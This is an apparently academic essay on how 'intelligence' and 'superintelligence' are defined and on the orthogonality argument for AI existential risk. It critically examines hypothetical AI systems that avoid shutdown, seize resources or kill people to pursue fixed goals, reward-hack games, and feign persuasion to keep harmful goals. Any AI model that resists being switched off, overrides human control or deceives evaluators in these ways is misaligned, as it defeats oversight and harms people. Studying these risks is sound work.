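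But some questions in ordinary language are already clear. Whether a railing will feel cold is a clear question, and the railing's temperature alone doesn't answer it. Similarly, someone who asks whether a machine would be wise enough to govern a country may be asking a good question that a performance-based definition leaves open. Strawson's objection is right about people who ask such questions, while Carnap's reply is right when the puzzle depends on an ambiguous word.

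### Keeping the same topic

Later philosophers tried to say how far a concept can change before people are talking about something else. In a 2000 paper on gender and race, Sally Haslanger argued that philosophers should ask what purposes a concept ought to serve and revise it accordingly. She proposed defining women partly by their subordinate position in society. Under this definition, someone whom everyone calls a woman is not one if she isn't subordinated, and some critics objected that Haslanger had changed the subject. She held that it can be reasonable to keep the old word if its central functions stay the same, for example if it still helps explain the core phenomena that people used it to describe.

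Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that topics are coarser than meanings, so people can stay on the same topic while the exact meaning of a word changes. Two people can discuss whether someone is tall even if one draws the line at 180 centimetres and the other at 185. His view is plausible for small changes in meaning but gives little guidance about large ones.

Haslanger's idea is more useful for "intelligence", provided that people say which function they care about. Calling someone intelligent helps others predict what that person can do and decide whose advice to follow. Bostrom's definition keeps the first function, since it concerns performance. It is a poor guide to whose advice to follow, because a machine could be extremely good at working out what would help people and still have a goal that leads it to mislead them. So whether Bostrom has kept to the topic depends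 on whether his reader wanted to know what a machine can do or whether to follow its advice.

### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a way to tell whether two people disagree about anything except a word. He begins with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, keeping the trunk between them. People disagree over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. Once people separate these meanings, they no longer disagree about anything.

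Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test has three steps.

1. Ban the suspect word. It is also sensible to ban its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree, and which is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement about it isn't verbal too, the original dispute was at least partly about the facts. If there isn't one, the dispute was probably verbal.

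A new sentence is part of the original dispute if settling it would settle the dispute. If reasonable parties came to agree that the new sentence was true, or that it was false, they would agree the same about the original. Chalmers excludes sentences that settle the dispute only by settling how to use the word. For example, people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but that is a disagreement about how to use "planet".

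Suppose Anna says that superintelligence is coming and Ben says that it is impossible. They then have to argue without using "superintelligence", "intelligent", "smart" or similar words. Anna says, "By 2060 there will be machines that design better chips, find more effective drugs and plan better military campaigns than the best human teams, and that far outdo people in almost every other field people care about."

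Ben might reply, "No machine will ever do that. These abilities interfere with each other, so a machine that is good at some of them will be worse than people at the rest." This is a disagreement about the facts. Anna says that superintelligence is coming and Ben says that it is impossible, but either would drop the claim if convinced that the other was right about whether Anna's machines will ever exist.

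Ben might instead say, "Perhaps they will do all of that, but they won't understand anything." He would then be accepting Anna's sentence while still calling superintelligence impossible, so they don't disagree about her sentence. If Anna has no opinion about understanding, their dispute is only about what "superintelligence" means. If she thinks the machines would understand what they were doing, she and Ben disagree about minds, but they still make the same predictions about chips, drugs and wars.

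Third, Ben might reply that nothing could solve every possible problem. Anna can agree, because she never claimed otherwise. Or he might say that the machines won't arrive before 2300. In that case "impossible" was an exaggeration, but he and Anna do disagree about the timing.

The people disagreeing may have to repeat the test, because their new sentences can also contain disputed words. For example, if they turn out to mean different things by a "better" military campaign, they can ban "better" and talk about territory, casualties and cost.

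Chalmers stresses that whether a question is verbal or factual depends on who is arguing and what they already agree about. Anna's dispute with Ben can therefore be about facts even if her dispute with someone else, in the same words, is verbal. So one verbal dispute about superintelligence doesn't justify dismissing the whole debate as semantics.

When two people offer rival definitions, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two new ones that differ only by a subscript. This helps with the argument between Hassabis and LeCun about whether human intelligence is general. "General₁" could mean able to solve a large share of all possible problems with the time and memory that people have, and "general₂" could mean able in principle to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors deny that people are general₁, while Hassabis claims that they are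 general₂. Each could accept the other's claim, so this part of the argument is verbal. They can still disagree about which kind of generality matters more to people who build AI.

The test would fail in a language with only one moral word, because people who gave up that word would still have moral disagreements but couldn't state them. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and he expects it only with words for especially basic concepts. "Intelligence" is unlikely to be one of them, because people can describe what a machine does, how it does it and whether it has experiences without using the word. If Anna and Ben agreed about all of that and still argued over whether the machine was *really* intelligent, they would probably be arguing only about English usage.

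Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says that philosophers should declare a dispute over if it is merely verbal. That isn't always right outside philosophy. Chalmers notes that a verbal question can have serious consequences when a law or contract uses the word, or when people react strongly to it, as they do to "torture". Microsoft and OpenAI might have agreed on everything a system could do and still had billions of dollars at stake in whether to call it AGI.

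Chalmers recommends replacing the question "What is X?" with the question of what we want X to explain or do, and then asking what could play that role. He had already taken this approach a year earlier in his argument from G and H.

### Three candidates compared

Carnap's conditions make it possible to compare definitions that do very different jobs. One candidate is Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Another is the formula that Legg and Hutter give for their definition of intelligence as success at goals in many environments. The score of an agent π is

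Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all computable environments μ with a limited total reward. V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment that takes ten bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes twenty. The third candidate is a benchmark score, the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly in a fixed exam.

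| Condition | Bostrom's definition | Legg and Hutter's formula | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | High for questions about what a machine can do | Moderate; it covers many goals but gives simple environments the most weight | Low; it covers one set of tasks |
| Exactness | Low; "greatly" and "virtually all" have no fixed limits | High once someone has chosen a programming language for K | High |
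| Fruitfulness | Moderate; it supports conclusions about what a machine could do but no numerical laws | High for theorems about ideal agents, low for predictions about real ones | Depends on whether the score predicts anything outside the exam |
| Simplicity | High | The formula is short, but nobody can apply it exactly | High |

Legg and Hutter's formula is incomputable, because no program can work out K for every environment. It can still be exact by Carnap's standard, which requires explicit rules but not a procedure that always gives an answer. Bridgman would have rejected it, because no operation that people can perform yields the score.

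The choice of programming language also matters, even though it changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which mathematicians usually ignore. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the formula, so a ten-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of 1,024. Two researchers who choose different languages could therefore rank the same two machines in opposite orders.

Anyone can apply a benchmark, but it may measure too little. Sritriratanarak and Garcia, for example, think the Turing test was flawed from the beginning, because Turing wrongly assumed that anything with enough skill at conversation must be intelligent. Some people have dropped the test now that language models seem to pass it, and critics have accused them of moving the goalposts. Sritriratanarak and Garcia reply that those who dropped the test have only noticed something it left out.

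That reply is fair if the people giving it can say what the test left out and how to look for it. Sritriratanarak and Garcia do say, since they require a system to learn and reason as well as to have knowledge. They also grant that language models are somewhat intelligent. The reply would be much less convincing from someone who added a new requirement each time a machine passed a test.

Which of the three candidates is best depends on the purpose. A laboratory comparing two models needs a benchmark, while someone describing the kind of machine that could transform the world is better off with Bostrom's definition, despite its vagueness.

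### Two redefinitions of intelligence

The computer scientist Pei Wang applied Carnap's four conditions to the term "artificial intelligence" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He sorted existing definitions by how a machine is supposed to resemble the human mind, such as in brain structure, outward behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems or the principles the mind follows. He argued that the choice of definition matters because it leads researchers to do different work. Someone who wants to copy the brain will study neurons, while someone who wants humanlike behaviour may build a chatbot.

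Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. This suits his purpose of giving the field a common object of study, but it doesn't measure how much a system can achieve. A machine that far exceeded people in every field but could learn nothing new would meet Bostrom's definition and fail Wang's. A puppy meets Wang's definition to some degree but poses no threat. So neither critics nor defenders can use Wang's definition to show whether a machine would be powerful or harmless.

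Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, redefines the word more radically. Choi's "intelligence density" is

I = log N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs that a system can produce and C is the length of its full description. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help anyone to predict another.

A table of the products of all pairs of single digits has 100 entries of about seven bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. Larger tables have lower densities, because their size in bits grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of entries. The method children learn at school takes about 800 bits, including the single-digit table, and works for numbers of any length. For numbers with *n* digits, its density is about 6.6*n* / 800, which is 0.08 for ten digits and 8 for a thousand. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain when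 its density grows without limit as the domain grows, so by this definition the school method knows multiplication, while the tables only memorize it.

This account clearly distinguishes memorizing from generalizing, but the measure differs greatly from ordinary judgments of intelligence. Choi estimates that describing a human brain takes about 10¹⁴ bits, so a brain that multiplies the same numbers as the 800-bit method has a density about 125 billion times lower. Choi accepts such results and treats low density in a single domain as a drawback that comes with breadth. The measure also doesn't account for whether outputs are correct. A source of truly random numbers technically meets the criterion for knowing, so Choi needs a separate correctness requirement to explain why such a source isn't directed at any task.

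Choi expects readers to object that the paper has redefined intelligence and has not shown that machines have it. Choi replies that this objection assumes a "real" intelligence that the definition misses, although no definition is generally accepted. Choi says the measure captures intelligence if intelligence is a natural kind, and otherwise still describes a real physical quantity that explains something.

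The claim about natural kinds is hasty. If there is a natural kind, a measure can miss it, just as a device that measures brightness doesn't measure heat. This can happen even without agreement about the kind, since people could measure the wrong thing while they still disagreed about what heat was. Choi also says that the measure matches people's intuitive judgments from rocks to brains, but leaves an experimental comparison to future work.

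The claim about explanation is a better defence, and the one Carnap would have made. A concept that separates memorizing from generalizing may be worth having whatever people call it. Choi also limits the paper's conclusions, setting consciousness aside and treating understanding as separate from knowing. Within those limits, the redefinition does no harm. But if someone cited the paper as proof that language models have what people ordinarily call intelligence, the objection would succeed.

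### When the subject has changed

In 1818 a New York merchant named Samuel Judd refused to pay the fish oil inspection fee on some barrels of whale oil, arguing that whales were not fish. A leading naturalist testified on his side, but the jury found against him. It made sense for zoologists to say that whales are not fish, but that was little evidence of what "fish" meant in a law that had not adopted their definition.

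"You changed the subject" is a good objection when someone establishes a conclusion using a new sense of a word and then reads it in the old sense. Replacing the word with its new definition is a way to check for this. If a company defines superintelligence as a score above 95 per cent on some exam and announces that superintelligence has arrived, the announcement means that a system scored above 95 per cent. Concluding that the machine Bostrom described now exists requires evidence that a system with that score also has the other abilities he described.

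Chalmers passes this check because his definition and his conclusion are both about behaviour. A reader who infers that the machines will be wise or conscious is using a different meaning of the term from the one he stipulated.

Critics can make the same mistake. Someone may define intelligence so that it requires understanding, argue that no machine can understand anything, and then reassure people that machines will never outdo human engineers or generals.

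## Whether intelligence means the same in every premise

The argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction requires a premise about what such a machine would aim at, as well as one about what it could do. A machine that outperformed everyone at engineering and strategy would be no threat if high intelligence always brought good aims. Both premises usually contain the word "intelligence", but some critics argue that it means something different in each. If they are right, the argument is invalid even if both premises are true.

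### The orthogonality thesis

The premise about aims is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that a system with "more or less any" degree of intelligence could, at least in theory, have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else, as saving money is for someone who wants a house. Bostrom compares intelligence and goals to the two orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph, where a point can be anywhere on one axis whatever its position on the other. So a machine of any intelligence might have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island, or of making as many paperclips as possible.

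The words "more or less" in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis is about what is possible and doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they wanted.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" here to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goals a system has. To show that it doesn't require rational preferences, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain, except pain that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational.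 Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, for example at moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

Bostrom treats morality in the same way. He allows that any fully rational being might understand moral facts and act on them. But a machine might lack the faculty this requires and still be extremely good at achieving its goals, and he argues that this ability matters most for predicting what the machine will do.

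### Müller and Cannon's charge

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk, which for them includes the risk of human extinction. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. A system with any level of intelligence can have any goals.
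3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true on the right interpretation, and say they are "not just complaining that central terms are undefined". They object that the argument equivocates. MIRI had distinguished equivocation from vagueness and said it could not find any equivocation in Bostrom.

Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, a broad set of cognitive abilities like the human one, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparing it with human performance in virtually all domains. They take general intelligence to include reflection on one's goals, whereas they think the second premise is about instrumental intelligence only. A defender of the argument might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so the same machine would have both. Müller and Cannon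 reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part, and that the rest of the machine's intelligence might lead it to give up a harmful goal.

The argument also has a gap unrelated to the meaning of "intelligence". Even if a machine *can* have any goal, it doesn't follow that it is at all likely to have a harmful one. *A tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* accuses defenders of moving from this possibility to a stronger claim, and so exaggerating the chance of hostile AI. Defenders could fill this gap with evidence about likely goals, but no evidence can fix an argument whose premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

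### General intelligence in both premises

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" one meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, the second premise becomes the claim that a machine with every human mental ability, at a far higher level, could have any goal. They think this is very implausible. People who had grown up wanting only to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and stop, so a machine that far exceeded people should be able to do the same.

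They consider four ways to resist this conclusion. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do it. It might reflect but never revise its goals, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

This shows that an intelligent system can change its goals after reflection, but not that every intelligent system will, which is what it would take to refute a thesis about what is possible. People who reflect also reach different conclusions. Two equally clever nationalists from rival countries may think hard about their loyalties and both keep them, because each loyalty comes from where the person grew up, not from a mistake in reasoning.

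Müller and Cannon read the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. The philosopher Dung objects in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that this misreads the thesis, which separates intelligence from goals, not from the ability to think about them. A superintelligence might answer questions about what it ought to do better than anyone, and write excellent papers on ethics, without having any motive to act on its conclusions.

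Müller and Cannon had considered a similar suggestion, that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They replied that defenders would have to argue for this, and would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. Their reply is fair, because an argument that relied on Dung's distinction would need the premise that a machine can know what is right without caring about it, and nobody can establish that premise by defining intelligence.

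### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

The other way to give "intelligence" one meaning is to use the instrumental sense in both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could be superintelligent in this sense, but they doubt that it would be out of control. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero already outplay people without threatening anyone. A chess program finds good moves but has no information about the rest of the world, including what the pieces look like.

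The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described a chess computer that becomes dangerous. As Müller and Cannon tell it, the computer's goal is to play chess as well as possible. After a lot of self-improvement, it realizes that it has to survive and that it would play better with more computing power and a reliable supply of electricity. It might then study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to reach its goal.

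Müller and Cannon point out that this computer has stepped outside the frame of the game, the set of things relevant to its problem. People do this easily. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. In war, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its frame from the chessboard to the power grid would stop before considering whether chess was worth all this.

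AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and massively improved version of AlphaGo, illustrates the difficulty. Defenders of the standard argument have to suppose that AlphaGo+++ can have some thoughts but not others.

| Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|
| I can win by robbing a bank and bribing my opponent | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I cannot win if someone turns me off | I am responsible for my actions |
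| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights |
| I should kill everyone, because that would improve my chances | Some things are more important than winning at Go |

The line between the two columns is less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon think. Everything on the left concerns what would help the machine win, while most of the thoughts on the right apply some other standard. But they have put some thoughts in the wrong column. They class the thought that world domination may cause suffering as inaccessible, but this is a fact the machine would need to know to predict how people would resist. They also class "Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones" as inaccessible, although a machine with inconsistent goals would waste effort undoing its own work.

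### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes two senses of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence can by definition consider anything that people can, so every thought in both columns is weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence can make a thought *less* strongly accessible. For example, a very intelligent machine is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false.

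He applies this to another thought from the inaccessible list, that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans doesn't change the number of wins, the statement is false, and the machine's intelligence leads it to reject the statement.

This reply depends on a strange reading of the statement, which most people would take to be about harm to humans. Häggström has a better answer. If "negative utility" means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine can work out that killing everyone has negative utility, but it has no reason to care, since its only goal is to win at Go.

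The same answer applies to frames. Omohundro's computer starts to think about electricity because electricity helps it play chess, so the wider frame still serves the old goal. It can also consider whether chess is worth the resources it takes, but it needs a standard to decide by, and chess may be the only one it has. Häggström says he would struggle to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. If he is right, both premises can use the same notion of intelligence, and the charge of equivocation fails. This doesn't settle whether a real machine would keep judging everything by its original goal.

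### Judging a new goal by the old one

Müller and Cannon rejected four suggestions, and Häggström agrees that two of them are wrong. He thinks a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and would act on whatever goals it had. He doesn't know how often it would reflect on its final goals, but he expects it would hardly ever revise them.

A machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might be prompted to ask whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its goal would still be to make paperclips, so it would compare the two options by how many paperclips each would produce. If it makes 1,000 a day and has a hundred days left, it would make 100,000 by keeping its goal but only 10,000 by changing it after ten days, so it would keep the goal.

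Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals goal-content integrity, and he lists situations in which it would fail. A machine might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or because part of its goal took up too much storage space and hardly ever mattered. Häggström adds a case in which a more powerful machine captures a paperclip maker and threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds, but promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captive agrees because this would leave more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, treat such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, which holds that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence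 in every environment. The weak version requires only that each combination be possible in some environment.

All of these machines judge the future by their present goal. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require a system to preserve its goal, because a system that drops its goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

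A critic of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says she is irrational on the first day if she doesn't press it, because she must keep the goal to get the wall painted. The critic is right if Marian wants a blue wall, since she can foresee that she won't get one without pressing the button. But if she only wants to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time, losing the goal doesn't count as failing.

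A little notation, adapted from the same discussion, makes the difference clearer. Let sₜ be the state of the world on day *t*, V₀ the score that the machine's present goal gives to a state, and Vₜ the score that its goal on day *t* will give. One machine tries to maximize

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

while another tries to maximize

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

The first machine protects its goal, while the second has a reason to replace its goal with an easy one, such as a goal that gives it the maximum score whenever the sky is above the ground. Both could be equally good at planning, so a machine's instrumental intelligence alone doesn't determine whether its goals will be stable.

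### Whether goals are stable by definition

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips and change its goal accordingly. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and then to pursue that.

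On this account, no machine could abandon a final goal because it had found a better one. If a machine made paperclips for ten years, read some moral philosophy and then spent ten years restoring forests, Häggström would say that making paperclips had never been its final goal. Apart from special deals like the kidnapper's, goal stability becomes true by definition, and no observation could count against it.

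The definition makes it much harder to identify a machine's goal. During the first ten years, nobody watching the machine could tell a permanent paperclip goal from one that would last only until the machine read moral philosophy. Someone who uses the definition therefore can't look at a machine that makes paperclips and conclude that it will never stop. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) raises a related problem by observing that Bostrom apparently never defines "final goal" in his book, although he relies on the possibility of goals that are stable and strong enough to override any other motive.

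Even with the definition in place, it is a factual question whether people will build very capable machines that judge every option, including changes to themselves, by a standard that no argument or discovery can alter. Häggström, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals until it settles somewhere. It might settle almost anywhere, as the orthogonality thesis suggests, or every capable machine might end up with the same goal. There might also be a limited number of goals on which machines could settle, in which case engineers would have to find out which ones were safe.

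Müller and Cannon acknowledge that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximizes whatever reward function it is given and has no way to revise it. Great ability and a fixed goal are therefore compatible in theory. But nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, so it is weak evidence about what real machines will do.

Dung offers evidence from reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding some results and not others. They can make a system excellent at pursuing almost any reward, including a bad one. Some game-playing systems, for example, have collected points by going in circles forever instead of playing as the designers intended, and their skill did not correct this pointless aim. But Dung says it is an open question whether engineers could use such a wide variety of rewards to train a system to handle a broad range of complicated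 real-world tasks. Systems trained in other ways may also not have goals in the same sense.

Evidence from human beings doesn't strongly support either side. Dung suggests that people's final goals might be biological drives, since nobody revises the goal of eating or breathing. But hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, so other goals can override even the drive to eat. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. A defender of these scenarios can agree that the two are connected in evolved creatures and still think that engineers could separate them, in which case the dispute is about which machines people are likely to build.

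### If there are moral facts

Häggström concedes that most of this reasoning would fail if a set of claims he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order were true: that objective moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent system can learn them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. A paperclip maker could then be expected to give up paperclips once it understood that they were not worth killing for. He admits that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

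Häggström doubts the Tall Order but doesn't claim to have refuted it. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues from moral realism and gives the orthogonality thesis a credence of about 50 per cent. Even at such odds, Häggström concludes that the risk shrinks but doesn't disappear. Moral facts might not protect us either. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure, in which case a moral machine might replace humans with matter arranged to produce more of it.

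Let *p* be the probability that the Tall Order is true, *q* the risk of extinction if it is, and *r* the risk if it isn't. The overall risk is

p × q + (1 − p) × r.

With invented values of 50 per cent for *p*, 5 per cent for *q* and 20 per cent for *r*, this comes to 12.5 per cent. A reader who finds moral realism convincing should therefore lower their estimate, but can't set it to zero unless they are certain of both the Tall Order and what morality requires.

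Dung finds another problem of definition. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is necessarily motivated to do it. They accept that a professor of ethics could give all the correct answers and feel no urge to behave well, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments. They can say the same about a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone, but that wouldn't stop the machine from killing. The Tall Order depends on the much stronger claim that learning the moral facts would change what a machine does.

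Müller and Cannon also consider the opposite assumption, that every goal is as good as any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. This would save the orthogonality thesis, but they say that people who warned of a "risk" could then mean only that extinction was bad by their own ethics. They couldn't discuss it with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man", since he is sceptical about moral facts himself and still discusses ethical questions almost every day.

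### Three meanings in one book

James Fodor finds three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks humans can do, a quantity measured on a single scale, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He argues that different parts of Bostrom's case need different conceptions, and that none of the three makes every part plausible.

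Fodor argues that rapid self-improvement requires intelligence to be a single quantity, because Bostrom's calculation makes the rate of growth depend on the current level of intelligence. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, no single variable can feed back on itself. One answer is that a machine could improve several abilities at once, but Fodor replies that the case for rapid growth is then considerably weaker. Chalmers does not need a general quantity because he uses one particular ability, G, but he still has to assume that G grows in the required way.

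Fodor also argues that skill at planning wouldn't be enough to give a machine all of Bostrom's "superpowers", such as scientific research and social manipulation. A defender suggests that a few general skills, such as knowing how to learn, might account for most of human reasoning. Fodor thinks that both human psychology and the history of AI count against this. The general-purpose models trained since then are evidence for the defender's view, though they don't show that planning alone brings the other abilities.

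Fodor's remaining objection is close to Müller and Cannon's. A machine with all human abilities could ponder moral dilemmas, interpret poetry and examine its own desires, and he finds it extraordinarily unlikely that such a machine would want only paperclips. Defenders answer that people with deep knowledge of literature, a talent for moral philosophy and great social skill have had terrible aims, and that paperclips stand for any goal alien to us. The human examples are good evidence that broad ability doesn't guarantee good aims, but they don't support the idea of a brilliant mind with one trivial aim. Fodor may therefore be right that the machine wouldn't want only paperclips, but this wouldn't show that it would be safe.

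### One requirement in every premise

Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, grants that "intelligence" has too many connotations. He says that "efficiency" would be a better term, and keeps the old word only because it is well established. The argument for existential risk can do without either word if every premise uses the same functional requirement:

*Given a goal, the system can find plans that achieve it more effectively than the best-organized groups of people could with the same resources, in virtually all domains of interest.*

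A system that meets this requirement can reason about ethics better than people when that serves its goal. The requirement does not specify the goal or whether the system ever questions it.

| Original wording | Restated with the requirement | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect | People will probably build a system that meets the requirement | Evidence that machines can have all the necessary abilities together |
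| It would be out of human control | Such a system could prevent people from stopping it, if that served its goal | Evidence about its access to the world and people's defences against it |
| Any level of intelligence can go with any goals | A system can meet the requirement and have a harmful final goal | Successful training of broadly capable systems on many different goals |
| Not stated | There is a substantial chance that such a system would have a harmful final goal and keep it | Evidence about which goals training produces, and whether they change as abilities grow |
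| Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk | There is a substantial chance that such a system would pursue a goal that leads to extinction, and people could not stop it | The premises above, if the harmful goal is one that leads to extinction |

Every term in the middle column keeps the same meaning from row to row, so the charge of equivocation no longer applies. A system that met the requirement would be a highly capable instrumental AI. Müller and Cannon deny that such an AI would be a superintelligence, but they accept that it could do very significant damage.

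The argument now needs evidence for its unstated premise that the very capable systems people actually build are likely enough to have harmful final goals and keep them. Researchers could give systems of different ability the same arguments against their goals and see which systems change their goals. But goal-content integrity would make the results hard to interpret, because a system that wanted to keep a harmful goal would have a reason to pretend it had been persuaded.

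## Whether the required capacities exist and reinforce each other

Even if all of an argument's premises use the same functional requirement, it still needs evidence that some system will meet that requirement. Many defenders expect AI to meet it by improving itself. Chalmers's version of this idea makes the empirical claims that some ability, G, amplifies itself and that the abilities people care about, H, rise with G. Some critics accept the terms of these claims but doubt that the claims are true.

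Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that they could then improve as fast, and for as long, as arguments for superintelligence require. In one model from Bostrom's book, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Even exponential growth can be much slower. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

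Fast growth also tends to stop. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A few years of rapid progress in AI would therefore not be enough to show that progress will continue until machines far surpass people.

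### Why growth might slow

Thorstad thinks a prediction this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, because there are several reasons to expect the opposite. One is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so keeping that pace took far more money and labour. He argues that machines doing research would have the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

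This is good evidence that each improvement will take more research than the last. But a machine that improves itself also adds to the research being done, so growth slows only if the difficulty rises faster than the research does. Suppose machines do all the research, doubling their ability doubles the research they do each month, and the first doubling takes a year. The table shows how long the later doublings take.

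| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

Ideas become harder to find in every row, yet in the top row any number of doublings could happen within four years if nothing else limited progress. Thorstad's figures for chips fit the same form. There were about twenty-one doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold fall in productivity means that each required roughly 15 per cent more research than the one before. Chip progress could have sustained itself if the better chips from each doubling had increased the amount of research by 15 per cent. Evidently this didn't happen, since companies had to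 supply the extra research themselves. But those chips were tools for human engineers, and the argument for superintelligence is about machines that could take over the engineers' work.

Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If AI makes a share *p* of some process *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. When *p* is nine-tenths, a hundredfold speedup of that part makes the whole only about nine times as fast, and no speedup can make it more than ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computer programs. In AI development, the slow part might be building a chip factory or a power station. Thorstad also expects physical limits to interfere. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it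 overheats.

His remaining reason is that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. A survey he cites covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, researchers used exponentially more computing power over time and got only linear gains in performance.

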